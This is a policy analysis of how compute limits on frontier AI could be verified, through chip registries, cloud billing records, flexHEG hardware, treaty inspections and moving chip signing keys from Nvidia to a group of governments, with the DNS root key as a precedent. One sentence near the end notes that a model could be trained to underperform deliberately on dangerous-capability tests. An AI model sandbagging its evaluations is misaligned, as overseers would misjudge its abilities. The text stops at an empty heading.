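*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) does suggest limits on computing. Companies would have to devote perhaps 70% of their computing to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Third-party auditors with extensive internal access would check the split. Petrie and Aarne worry about this kind of claim because a company could misreport training as inference, and a trustworthy count would help the auditors catch it. But Lifland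 and colleagues think the government could already require companies to slow down with "essentially no further preparation", an advantage it would lose by waiting for new chips.

A compute count would help much less with the proposed speed limits. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model can work on its successors, and Lifland and colleagues suggest one of about nine months. Enforcing either requires knowing which model helped with which piece of research, and the number of operations used to train each model does not show that.

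### Cloud records as an alternative

Petrie and Aarne accept that cloud companies could verify how developers use chips under domestic regulation. They designed flexHEG mainly for states that may not share such an intermediary.

Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data for billing. Ansari lists hardware configurations, chip-hours, network layout and power draw, and rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. Cloud companies can also suspend customers who break the rules. One proposal Ansari cites would have them add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At the H100's rate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 28 million chip-hours, which a cloud company would probably notice in its billing records.

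Bills do not show what the customer was computing, so a regulator would still have to ask whether those hours went to one model or to many. A developer could also split a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations evenly over five cloud companies, so that each would see only 20% of the threshold. The companies could catch this by sending their totals to one agency, provided they also checked who really owned each account. That would be far easier than redesigning the chips, although a customer could still move to a country with looser rules.

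The bigger gap is computing that developers own. Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so a rule that depends on cloud companies would have Google reporting on itself. A signed count would be most valuable here, because the certificate would accompany the model whoever owned the data centre. But these are also large companies within reach of American courts, and an embedded evaluator could look at their job schedules directly.

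The count would also take years to become available. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the new hardware built in would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, starting when the manufacturer begins serious work. If Nvidia began in December 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. Until then, a US regulator could get most of what it needs from billing records and auditors, and would have little reason to reuse the export-control system.

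## Reuse for verifying an international agreement

Billing records and auditors can work under domestic regulation because a court can punish a company that falsifies its figures. An American inspector at a Chinese government data centre, or a Chinese inspector in Texas, would have no such court. Evidence of compliance would have to convince a government that suspects cheating, without exposing the inspected country's secret models, data and code.

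No treaty requires such evidence yet. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). That month, Chinese and Western researchers concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) that finding methods acceptable to both countries would take more research and testing.

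### When a rival state holds the chip

A smuggler wants working chips and little attention, while a government can have engineers at a semiconductor laboratory study some of its chips for years. Ansari describes how attack methods change with the attacker. Companies mostly alter firmware or disguise their workloads. Better-funded groups can buy equipment that works out a secret key from tiny changes in a chip's power use. State laboratories can open a chip, probe its circuits and rewire them with an ion beam.

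Rewiring chips one at a time would take far too long for a cluster of 100,000, but some violations need very few chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the flexHEG volume by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, separates attacks by the number of devices they require. A state would have to compromise many devices to train a forbidden model, but might need to compromise only one to take a powerful finished model out of the protected system.

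Who made the chip also matters. Suppose a treaty between the US and China caps the size of training runs, and both countries use Nvidia's chips. American inspectors in China would worry mainly that Chinese engineers had tampered with the chips. Chinese inspectors in Texas would also have to worry that Nvidia, under pressure from the US government, had signed firmware that undercounts operations, in which case even a chip nobody had tampered with would report a false count with a valid signature.

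The same feature could therefore give Washington fairly good evidence about a Chinese data centre but give Beijing almost none about an American one. This gap is serious because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The inspected side also has fears. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

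The basic question also changes if China joins a treaty, because many chips will be there legitimately and inspectors will want to know how many there are and what they are computing.

### Declaring the chips that already exist

Most existing chips would enter a treaty regime through the declarations Koopmanschap and Barten describe, in which each state lists its stock when it joins. A chip registry could help inspectors check those lists. Suppose Malaysia declared 80,000 chips and the US Commerce Department's registry showed that 100,000 had gone there. Malaysia would have to explain the other 20,000, and inspectors could visit a random sample of the registered addresses.

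The registry would be much less useful for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. It would omit chips that never left the United States and would list smuggled chips in China, at best, under their first buyer's address. The smuggled chips in the estimate Tavenner cites reached China before any registry under the Act could have started.

Company records could fill some of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the facilities that house about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

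Chips that Chinese firms design and Chinese factories make would have no entry in an American registry and no Nvidia key. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas such as lithography, but another that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. As these chips improve, a treaty can rely less on American exports as its starting point. China would have to declare its own production, and inspectors would need access to its factories. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chips, data centres, chip factories and some factory equipment, with random inspections of all of them.

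Aarne and Petrie think a census based on chipmakers' records and existing government registries could reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own most of the chips. They accept that it could never rule out a secret government data centre, partly because governments can press companies to falsify records. Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried, and expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a treaty regime to fail as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing.

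These views are compatible if the treaty's threshold is high. If a violation takes 100,000 chips, inspectors can miss a few thousand and still catch it. If 5,000 chips became enough, the same error would let a state break the treaty undetected.

### Why the existing security modules fall short

Inspectors who found every chip would still need to know what each one was doing. Aarne and Petrie have several objections to getting this information from the security modules that Nvidia already builds into its chips. Manufacturers integrate such modules tightly with their own processors, so a government could not easily order another company to copy the security functions alone. A Chinese chipmaker would have to build an equivalent, and inspectors would have to evaluate it separately.

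Commercial designers also prepare for weaker attackers. They hurry to release chips before their competitors, which leaves less time for security testing, and most buyers can't judge how secure the chips are. Baker and colleagues found the record of such security features "mixed at best". In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in its own and AMD's systems for protecting data and verifying firmware. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to convince chip companies that they may have to give up some performance for security.

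Engineers can fix some firmware flaws remotely, but not flaws in the silicon or in firmware permanently burned in at the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Governments may also fear deliberately planted weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A change to a chip's physical structure is harder to find than a flaw in a published standard, which cryptographers can study. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify chip design and fabrication, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or swap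 one piece of silicon for another inside the package.

### Routes to a design that both sides trust

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology. The body would then have to choose some combination of reviewing an existing design, developing a new one jointly, and having rival blocs supply overlapping parts.

Reviewing an existing design is the only approach that could make use of the security modules already in deployed chips. Engineers from several countries would examine the module, and its designers would justify each choice. This works best for firmware, software and the processor's logic, which reviewers can check after the module has been designed. Physical defences are much harder to check. Reviewing Nvidia's modules would also require the company to disclose a great deal to Chinese engineers, and reviewers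 might find a flaw that nobody could repair.

A joint design would let each government question every decision as engineers made it, and a choice with no good explanation would stand out. The governments could start from open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which provide designs for roots of trust, or seL4, an operating system kernel with mathematical proofs of correctness. Today's chips don't contain a jointly built design, and chips that did would take years to replace them.

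If governments could not cooperate even that closely, two blocs could each make a security processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. Every message would have to pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would then be useless unless the other had the same one. A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it believed the blocs were not colluding.

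This moves the problem to the part that compares the outputs, which needs its own protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing it inside several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They think the extra cost would be tolerable if it raised security from about 5% to 10% of the chip's price. A cheaper option is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each has a strong motive to make one its rival can't open. They would not extend this to the processor itself, because the bloc that built it could hide a flaw in the licensing function and use it to shut down the other's chips.

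Neither a joint design nor a duplicated one would use the modules inside today's chips. The chips might still stay in use with either design if engineers could fit the new processor and enclosure around them. Aarne and Petrie hope owners could send back some existing chips for this kind of retrofit. Inspectors would rely on the added equipment rather than on the chip doing the calculations.

### How much a random sample can show

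Trusting a chip's design is not enough, because a factory could secretly build something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says high-tech location checks could require states to evaluate one another's chip designs and test finished chips. Testing every chip in depth is impractical, partly because the most thorough method destroys the chip by removing its layers one by one to photograph them.

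Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample of perhaps 1 in 1,000 finished devices. If a cheating state slips *n* compromised devices into the supply and inspectors test each device with probability *p*, every compromised device escapes with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that inspectors test at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 1,000 compromised devices and a rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%. The result depends heavily on how many devices the state needs to compromise.

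| Compromised devices | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% |

Sampling devices provides strong evidence that a state has no secret training cluster of 100,000 chips, but almost no protection against a state that needs only one compromised device to steal a model. Inspectors would have to sample about 3% of all devices to have a 95% chance of testing at least one of 100 compromised devices.

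If inspectors tested 1 in 1,000 chips from a stock of one million H100s, at $30,000 each, and every test destroyed the chip, the lost hardware would cost about $30 million, or 0.1% of the stock's value. Money is therefore not the main obstacle.

The formula assumes that a test always exposes a compromised device. If tests did so only half the time, the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 would fall from 63% to 39%. Inspectors would also need something to compare the sample with. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier would have to check both that the chip matches its claimed design and that the design contains no back door. Comparing sampled Nvidia chips with each other could show that they were all the same, but not that their design had no back door.

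Random selection has to continue after testing. Aarne and Petrie would assign chips at random to testing sites and then to customers, so that a state that had corrupted a batch couldn't have it tested at a friendly laboratory or buy it all back. Nvidia's existing customers chose their own suppliers and batches, so inspectors can't recreate this protection for chips already in use. They could still sample chips at random from data centres if they had a reliable list to draw from.

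### Evidence of tampering or protection against it

A device is tamper-proof if nobody can interfere with it successfully, and tamper-evident if interference leaves marks that an inspector can find. A tamper-proof chip would be more useful, since it would keep enforcing the rules in a secret data centre. But flexHEG researchers quoted by Ansari estimate that high physical security "could take several years", and nobody has shown that a chip can resist a state laboratory indefinitely.

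Ansari argues that a treaty should rely on tamper evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA combines accounts of declared material with inspections and cameras, so a state can still move uranium but is likely to leave evidence if it does. Chip security has to make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and smugglers, while for states it has to make cheating visible.

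The lower standard is also much easier to apply to chips already in use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could add to existing data centres within one to three years. The enclosure might use seals, locks and cameras, and adapting existing methods would take an estimated 2 to 10 person-years. Aarne and Petrie add that devices could log when they lose power, so their owner would have to explain any outage long enough for someone to open them.

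Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the chip. Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could do without a registry only if devices were perfectly tamper-proof, could block every violation and faced no competition from unprotected chips. They consider this very unlikely at first. Relying on tamper evidence therefore makes the registry and inspectors more important. It is also unsuitable for some uses, because it reveals tampering without preventing it. An inspector who finds a broken seal can report that a state has disabled an operating licence, but the chip will keep running in the meantime. Finding a broken seal also does not undo the theft of a model.

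A seal does not reveal a back door built into the chip before it left the factory, so seals have to work alongside checks on design and production.

### Checks that don't rely on the chip

Inspectors can avoid trusting the chip by monitoring the data that enters and leaves the data centre. This would work equally well for Chinese-made chips and old Nvidia chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the data that passes through it and sends inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work could have produced that data.

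The operator can use a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that copies the light without processing it, to watch the hashes leave and confirm that nothing else is leaking to the inspectors. The gateway also rewrites packet timings and spare fields, where the operator could otherwise hide messages. The design does not require the operator and the inspectors to trust the same processor.

Random sampling works better here. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will catch at least one with 96% probability, however many records there are. A state can still run a forbidden computation inside the cluster, but it would struggle to get the results out through the cables. The method assumes that guards or cameras stop anyone from carrying the results out. The gateway is still a design, and the team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

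*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an inspector who trusts an external power meter and checks whether the electricity used is consistent with the work the operator declared. The operator controls the clock speeds, number formats and idle states, which all affect how much electricity a calculation uses. The meter also can't confirm that the declared work took place, so inspectors need another method for that, such as rerunning parts of the work on computers they trust.

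Zero-knowledge proofs are mathematical proofs that let anyone check a computation without seeing its private contents or trusting the hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares them with secure areas inside chips, which are fast but require trust in the vendor. Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation, and Ansari cites earlier research that found them too inefficient for verifying large training runs.

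Baker and colleagues think devices outside the chip avoid the worst hardware problems, because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. Keeping errors small might still take one sensor per chip, which means making and installing millions. Tapping all the traffic between chips would require chipmakers to redesign some networking equipment. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, although a state might restrict a secret project to a few loyal people.

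If all of these methods fail, inspectors can have the chips turned off. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires owners to power down AI hardware when inspectors can't verify its use well enough, and to let inspectors keep confirming that it is off. This works with any make of chip, even one with no security features.

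### What a treaty could take from the export system

Despite its gaps, the chip registry is the most valuable feature to reuse for a treaty. Ansari rates chip registries, physical inspections and power monitoring highly for treaties because they resemble what the IAEA already does. A treaty would also need rules that let foreign inspectors see the records.

Staff who have audited data centres abroad will know how owners hide or move chips, so they could also train treaty inspectors. However, Beijing would probably not accept BIS officers as neutral. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected state accompany the inspectors throughout, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for AI.

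Location pings would need new servers run by operators that both sides accept. Even then, the pings could only confirm that declared chips had stayed where inspectors last saw them.

| Asset from the export system | Value for a treaty between rivals |
|---|---|
| Chip registry | Transfers, as a partial list of exported chips |
| Trained staff | Transfer as expertise, but not as neutral inspectors |
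| Trusted servers | Need rebuilding under joint control, and cover declared chips only |
| Nvidia's security modules | Usable in the interim at most, then need review or replacement |
| Keys and firmware channel | Need rebuilding so that no one company or government can act alone |
| Reports of diversion to BIS | Useless as a treaty procedure, though old reports may help find chips |
| Nvidia's attestations about American data centres | Useless to China without independent checks |

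For most chips in use today, verifying a treaty would start with declarations, seals, meters and visits, none of which requires the chip to have a governance feature. Audits that an exporter used to comply with the Chip Security Act might be almost as useful to a treaty body as location pings.

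## Moving keys and verification authority from chipmakers to an international body

Location pings, attestations and operating licences depend on secret keys, unlike seals, meters and site visits. For chips already in data centres, the chipmaker holds the important keys. A treaty body that wanted to rely on these features would have to take over the chipmaker's role as keyholder for millions of chips that other people own.

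### Who can command an installed chip

A verifier, a licence issuer and a firmware signer can hold different powers over an installed chip. The verifier only collects information, while the licence issuer can slow or stop the chip. The firmware signer can replace the code that determines which licences the chip accepts and which servers it responds to, so it can take over both other roles with one update.

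Nvidia signs the firmware for its own chips. Even if an international body issued every licence and ran every server, Nvidia could undo both arrangements, and so could a government able to give Nvidia orders.

Some verification designs also control chip use, as licensing does. If a chip locks itself whenever it can't get a quick enough reply from an approved server, the server's operator decides where people can use chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie point out that this operator still couldn't treat chips in the same place differently, whereas a licence issuer could refuse one customer and serve another next door.

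The chipmaker also vouches for each chip's identity. To check an attestation, a verifier has to know which public key belongs to which real chip, and the manufacturer typically supplies the list of keys. A dishonest manufacturer could add keys for chips that don't exist. Petrie and Aarne suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that every party monitoring production publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. This authority is the easiest to share because the chips don't have to change, although for chips already sold the other parties would have to start from Nvidia's list.

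### What a signed update can change

Moving authority over a chip means changing which public keys its root of trust accepts when it checks firmware. Giving an international body a copy of Nvidia's private key would achieve little, because Nvidia could keep a copy and the chip could not distinguish Nvidia's signatures from the body's.

Petrie and Aarne propose that a signed update could change who approves later updates and how many approvers must sign. An update could also replace the licence issuer's public key, the list of servers the chip responds to, and the rules the processor enforces. It could not change anything built into the silicon at the factory, such as the keys fused into an H100. FlexHEG devices would avoid depending on one company because their makers would load the approving states' public keys during assembly.

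If Nvidia signed new H100 firmware that required several governments to approve any further update, the firmware could enforce this only while it was running. If the hardware still checked only for Nvidia's signature at power-up, Nvidia could sign a version without the requirement, and a cooperative owner could load it. A chip designer could prevent this by including blank slots for later keys and a fuse that can permanently void the vendor's key. Without these, the chip would accept Nvidia's signature for as long as it worked.

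An AI accelerator also contains components from several manufacturers, many with their own firmware. Petrie and Aarne see this as an opportunity, since a network controller might enforce rules without help from the main chip's designer. But if several components could affect enforcement, a treaty body would have to replace several companies' keys.

### A migration from Nvidia to five governments

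*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* sketches a path in which governments first require verification systems for export control, later extend them to frontier AI companies, and then set up an international body to oversee them. The vendor's keys would still control the systems when that body started work.

Suppose the chips have replaceable keys, and five governments have each created a key. They agree to require a quorum signature, an approval that counts only when at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed, in this case three of the five. The governments could then take over from the chipmakers in stages.

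| Stage | Signatures the chip requires | Can Nvidia update the chip alone? | Can the governments do so without Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the new signers | Nvidia's | Yes | No |
| Run both sets | Nvidia's, while the chip tests the governments' signatures | Yes | No |
| Require joint signatures | Nvidia's and any three governments' | No | No |
| Retire Nvidia's key | Any three governments' | No | Yes |

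Nvidia begins by signing an update that adds the governments' five public keys to the chip. For some months, every new release carries both Nvidia's and the governments' signatures. The chip uses only Nvidia's to decide whether to accept a release, but records whether it would have accepted the governments', so it keeps working if an official signs the wrong file or a government loses a key.

Letting the chip accept *either* set of keys during the transfer would be simpler but dangerous. A thief could take over the chip by stealing Nvidia's key alone or any three of the others, and each side could sign an update that removed the other's keys.

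Once the chip requires signatures from both Nvidia's keys and the international body's, neither side can change the firmware alone. Nvidia has to sign the next update, which revokes its own key, so the US government could stop the migration at this point by ordering the company not to sign. If the update goes through, rollback protection stops the owner from restoring the old firmware, because the chip keeps a version number in protected memory and rejects any older version.

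Inspectors then have to confirm that every chip has made the change. They request a fresh attestation of each chip's firmware version and current list of signers, and check the replies against the chip registry to find any that have not responded. They could also ask Nvidia to sign a harmless test update with its old key, then try to install it on a random sample of chips, all of which should reject it.

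The inspectors have to test the chips because they can't verify what Nvidia does with its key. A signature is enough to prove that Nvidia signed an update, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving Nvidia didn't sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key.

### Where the migration fails

A chip that stays switched off throughout the migration will still accept Nvidia's keys when someone turns it on. A government could exploit this by reporting some chips as lost and moving them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and suggest that refusing operating licences to the missing chips could rebuild confidence. This only works on chips that already need a licence to run.

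Copied keys are harder to deal with. Even if Nvidia destroyed its signing key in front of witnesses, nobody could be sure that it was the only copy. Voiding the key on each chip makes any copies useless for signing that chip's firmware, but it doesn't help with the secret keys that the chips use to sign their own replies. If Nvidia or an intelligence agency had kept copies of those secret keys, it could forge statements that the chips had voided Nvidia's key.

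Nvidia's engineers would also keep writing the firmware, so Beijing would still worry about American pressure on the company. Five governments could sign a firmware file without understanding it. They could check it only if they had the source code and could compile it into exactly the file they were signing. If Nvidia refused to supply patches, the governments couldn't fix the firmware on chips they controlled.

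### How many signatures

To verify a quorum signature, the chip computes a hash of the new firmware and checks the attached signatures against it. It ignores signatures from parties not on its list, counts each party only once, and accepts the firmware when it reaches *k* valid signatures. Without the rule against duplicates, a thief with one key could reach *k* by submitting the same signature repeatedly.

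If the threshold is *k* of *n*, any *k* parties can pass a rule, and blocking one takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. A forger therefore needs *k* stolen keys. For a chip, a lost key has the same effect as a refusal, so losing *n* − *k* + 1 keys freezes the system.

| Signatures required | Stolen keys needed to forge an approval | Lost keys that freeze the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
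| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed number of signers, more protection against theft means less protection against loss. A system that has to survive two stolen keys and two lost ones needs at least five signers.

If each of the five keys independently had a 5% chance of being lost, a system that required all five would have about a 23% chance of freezing, compared with 0.1% for a system that required any three. If each key instead had a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief could forge an approval would be about 1 in 860 with three keys required and about 1 in 3 million with all five required. These figures are too optimistic if the losses are connected. Five governments that store their keys in the same model of device could lose them all to a single flaw.

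During the joint stage of the migration, a forger would need Nvidia's key and three of the governments' keys. But losing Nvidia's key alone would block firmware updates on every chip.

Suppose the five signers are the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, China and India, and any three can approve a rule. The first three, which already cooperate on chip controls, could pass a rule aimed at Chinese data centres. Aarne and Petrie say that when *k* of *n* signers must approve, a state needs *n* − *k* votes to protect itself, but it needs one more than that. If China controlled two of the five votes, the other three signers could still pass the rule. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto in any case, so they concentrate on systems in which every member of a small group must agree.

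One proposal would have chips accept an operating licence signed by any one of several major states, so a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. But China could then license any chip smuggled into the country, so the rule that makes licensing safe for Beijing to accept in a treaty would also make it useless to Washington for export control.

### Rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie develop an update scheme for flexHEG devices in which every approver must sign a new ruleset before the devices will accept it. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could share one collective approver. A larger group would protect better against abuse but would agree on new rules more slowly, and the member least worried about a risk would decide whether the group acted on it.

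Each update expires after a set time, perhaps three months, measured by the device's own clock. If the owner doesn't install a new one before then, the device locks or allows only a restricted set of uses. Without a deadline, a state could delay installing a strict new ruleset until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break it. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. The owner can carry the signed file in by hand, so this also works for data centres with no internet connection.

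Because rulesets expire, any approver could threaten to lock all the chips within three months by refusing to sign anything. This would be most dangerous if the approver had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips and could shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the current ruleset without changing it.

With five approvers, for example, a new rule might need all five signatures, while extending the old one might need only three. A single government could then block the new rule, but the chips would keep running under the old one. The chips would lock only if three governments refused to sign an extension.

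As a result, the existing rules stay in force during any deadlock, and a state that likes them can keep them by refusing to sign anything else. The first ruleset therefore matters a great deal, and after a migration from Nvidia it might be whatever the company's firmware already enforced.

Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose all five approvers sign a ruleset on 1 January that expires on 1 April, and on 1 March they all sign a stricter replacement. If one signature were enough to extend a ruleset, one government could secretly extend the old one to 1 July and load the extension onto 10,000 of its own chips. Those chips would have a valid approval and could not detect that the stricter rules existed.

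Requiring three signatures forces a government that wants to cheat to find two accomplices, but it also lets any three governments threaten a shutdown. With three approvers and a threshold of two, any two could make demands of the third by refusing to sign an extension.

Chips could also report which ruleset they are running, although a government could claim that chips with the old rules had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to approve two rulesets for the same period, but they leave the details to further research. Each side would have to trust these devices, but inspectors would need to watch only a handful of them rather than millions of AI chips.

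### The internet's root zone

The US government has given up a comparable authority before, over the root zone of the Domain Name System, which converts names such as *example.org* into numerical addresses. The root zone is the file that records who runs .com, .uk and every other top-level domain. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, and many check the answers using signatures that lead back to a single root key. These resolvers store the public half of that key, much as a chip stores its maker's public key.

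From 1998 to 2016, the American company Verisign and its predecessor edited, published and distributed the internet's root zone file under an agreement with the US Commerce Department, according to *Verisign Cooperative Agreement*, published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Verisign needed authorisation to change the file from NTIA, which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. ICANN, a California nonprofit, coordinated the domain name system under a separate US contract.

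NTIA announced in March 2014 that it would hand over its role. ICANN and Verisign ran a system without NTIA's approval step alongside the old one for 90 days. Removing that step was the only technical change in the transfer, according to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition* (2016). ICANN's contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal court in Texas refused to block the transfer (NTIA, *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*, 2016). On 20 October, NTIA stopped requiring Verisign to seek authorisation.

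IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* shows that the same DNS root key stayed in use from July 2010 to October 2018, so resolvers needed no new key when US oversight ended in 2016. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the set of coordinating functions that ICANN manages.) The US government gave up a legal power of approval over a system whose keys other people operated. A treaty on AI chips would need a similar legal transfer and would also have to replace the keys.

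The root key's managers use quorums like the ones described above. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), staff can use the key only when three of seven "crypto officers" are present, so nobody could sign if five stayed away. The officers come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with Verisign, ICANN or the ICANN contractor that operates the key. Outsiders also hold seven shares of the master key that protects the backups. Recovering it takes five shares, so losing three would prevent recovery. Every holder has to prove once a year that they still have their share.

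These officers have much less power than a government that held a signing key. They activate the signing equipment but don't decide what the root zone contains. Their credentials stay in safe deposit boxes inside the operator's buildings, and the policy gives every smartcard the same published PIN, 11223344. Three officers together could not sign anything without the operator's machines. The system protects well against one dishonest employee but poorly against the government of the country where the buildings are.

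A quorum can also fail for ordinary reasons. Key holders could not travel during the pandemic, which delayed preparations for the key change planned for 2021, according to a timeline from NOG.fi. Each root-key signature is valid for at most 21 days, so a long interruption could have stopped resolvers from verifying names. In April 2020, IANA revised its policy on producing extra signatures further ahead in an emergency. The operator would keep these signatures locked away until they were due. Governments could pre-sign extensions for AI chips in the same way, but a government could also use a stored extension to keep its own chips on old rules.

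Replacing a key is slow even when everyone cooperates. IANA published the new DNS root key in January 2025 and started signing with it on 11 October 2026. Resolvers still trust the old key, which IANA plans to revoke in January 2027 and remove that March. The previous change was delayed from 2017 to 2018 because of what NOG.fi calls "noisy metrics". This time, ICANN found before the switch that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key. If 5% of the world's frontier AI chips had not switched to a new key, about a million would still accept the old signer's signatures.

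Changing the type of signature takes longer. *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (Pavez, 2026) announced a plan to create a DNS root key with a new algorithm in 2027 and retire the old one by 2030, running both in parallel. A software update can add the new algorithm to resolvers, but might not be able to add it to a chip that checks signatures with a circuit or program fixed in silicon. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG signatures to resist quantum computers, which is easier to arrange before the chips are manufactured.

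People who run DNS resolvers want the correct root key because their users can't reach websites without it, whereas a state hiding a training run wants its chips to keep the wrong key. The root key also can't switch off anyone's computer. When Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022 to revoke Russia's top-level domains, ICANN replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority" (Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*). A body that issued operating licences for AI chips would find it harder to say that, because it could disable chips by withholding their licences.

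The transfer also left the operator and the root key in the United States. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires the operator to be a wholly US-owned California nonprofit with all its primary operations and systems in the country. The two sites that hold the root key are in Virginia and California. Hawker (2025), in *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, urged ICANN to move one of them to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland, but noted that the contract forbids this. A review of the contract that year made recommendations on other subjects, including how often to hold reviews (ICANN (2025)).

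Verisign also remained the root zone maintainer, now under contract to ICANN. CircleID's *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* reports a second eight-year term. Under the original agreement, the internet community could have required ICANN to replace Verisign after three years (ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)* (2016)).

Beijing would be unlikely to accept the same arrangement for AI chips, with Nvidia as the contractor and the signing equipment in Virginia. It would probably want its own key on its own territory, and a signing threshold that no group of American allies could reach without that key.

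## General-purpose platforms and single-purpose mechanisms

Whoever holds a chip's keys can only make it do what its hardware allows. Engineers can build a single-purpose mechanism, such as a circuit that can only sign replies to location pings. They can also add a small programmable processor, which makes the chip a platform that accepts new rules after it is sold. FlexHEG is the most developed proposal for such a platform.

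### Inside a flexHEG device

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a guarantee processor, a secure enclosure and an updatable ruleset. The guarantee processor is a small computer that all data and instructions pass through when entering or leaving the AI chip. It can sign reports about the chip's work and encrypt data so that only an approved device can read it.

How much data the processor can observe depends on where engineers put it. An H100 can exchange about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 over its link to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these streams would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power, respectively. A processor beside the memory would observe the most data, but it would have to keep up with the fastest stream. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with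 the network controller, which outside suppliers could modify.

The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If sensors detect a break-in, a circuit erases the secret keys and can blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. The designers keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The case also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, and any opening for air or coolant is a possible way in for an attacker.

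The ruleset is software. When one is loaded, the guarantee processor can block a calculation that would break a rule, for example by taking a training run over a limit. Otherwise, the device only produces signed reports, which its owner can show to others.

These reports can cover much more than the amount of computation. A government could prove that a model scored below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities without revealing the model, while the examiner kept the questions secret. Researchers have built a prototype of such a test using the security features of existing chips. But a developer could train the model to deliberately do badly on the test, and nobody has a reliable way to rule that out.

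### Narrow circuits with broad powers

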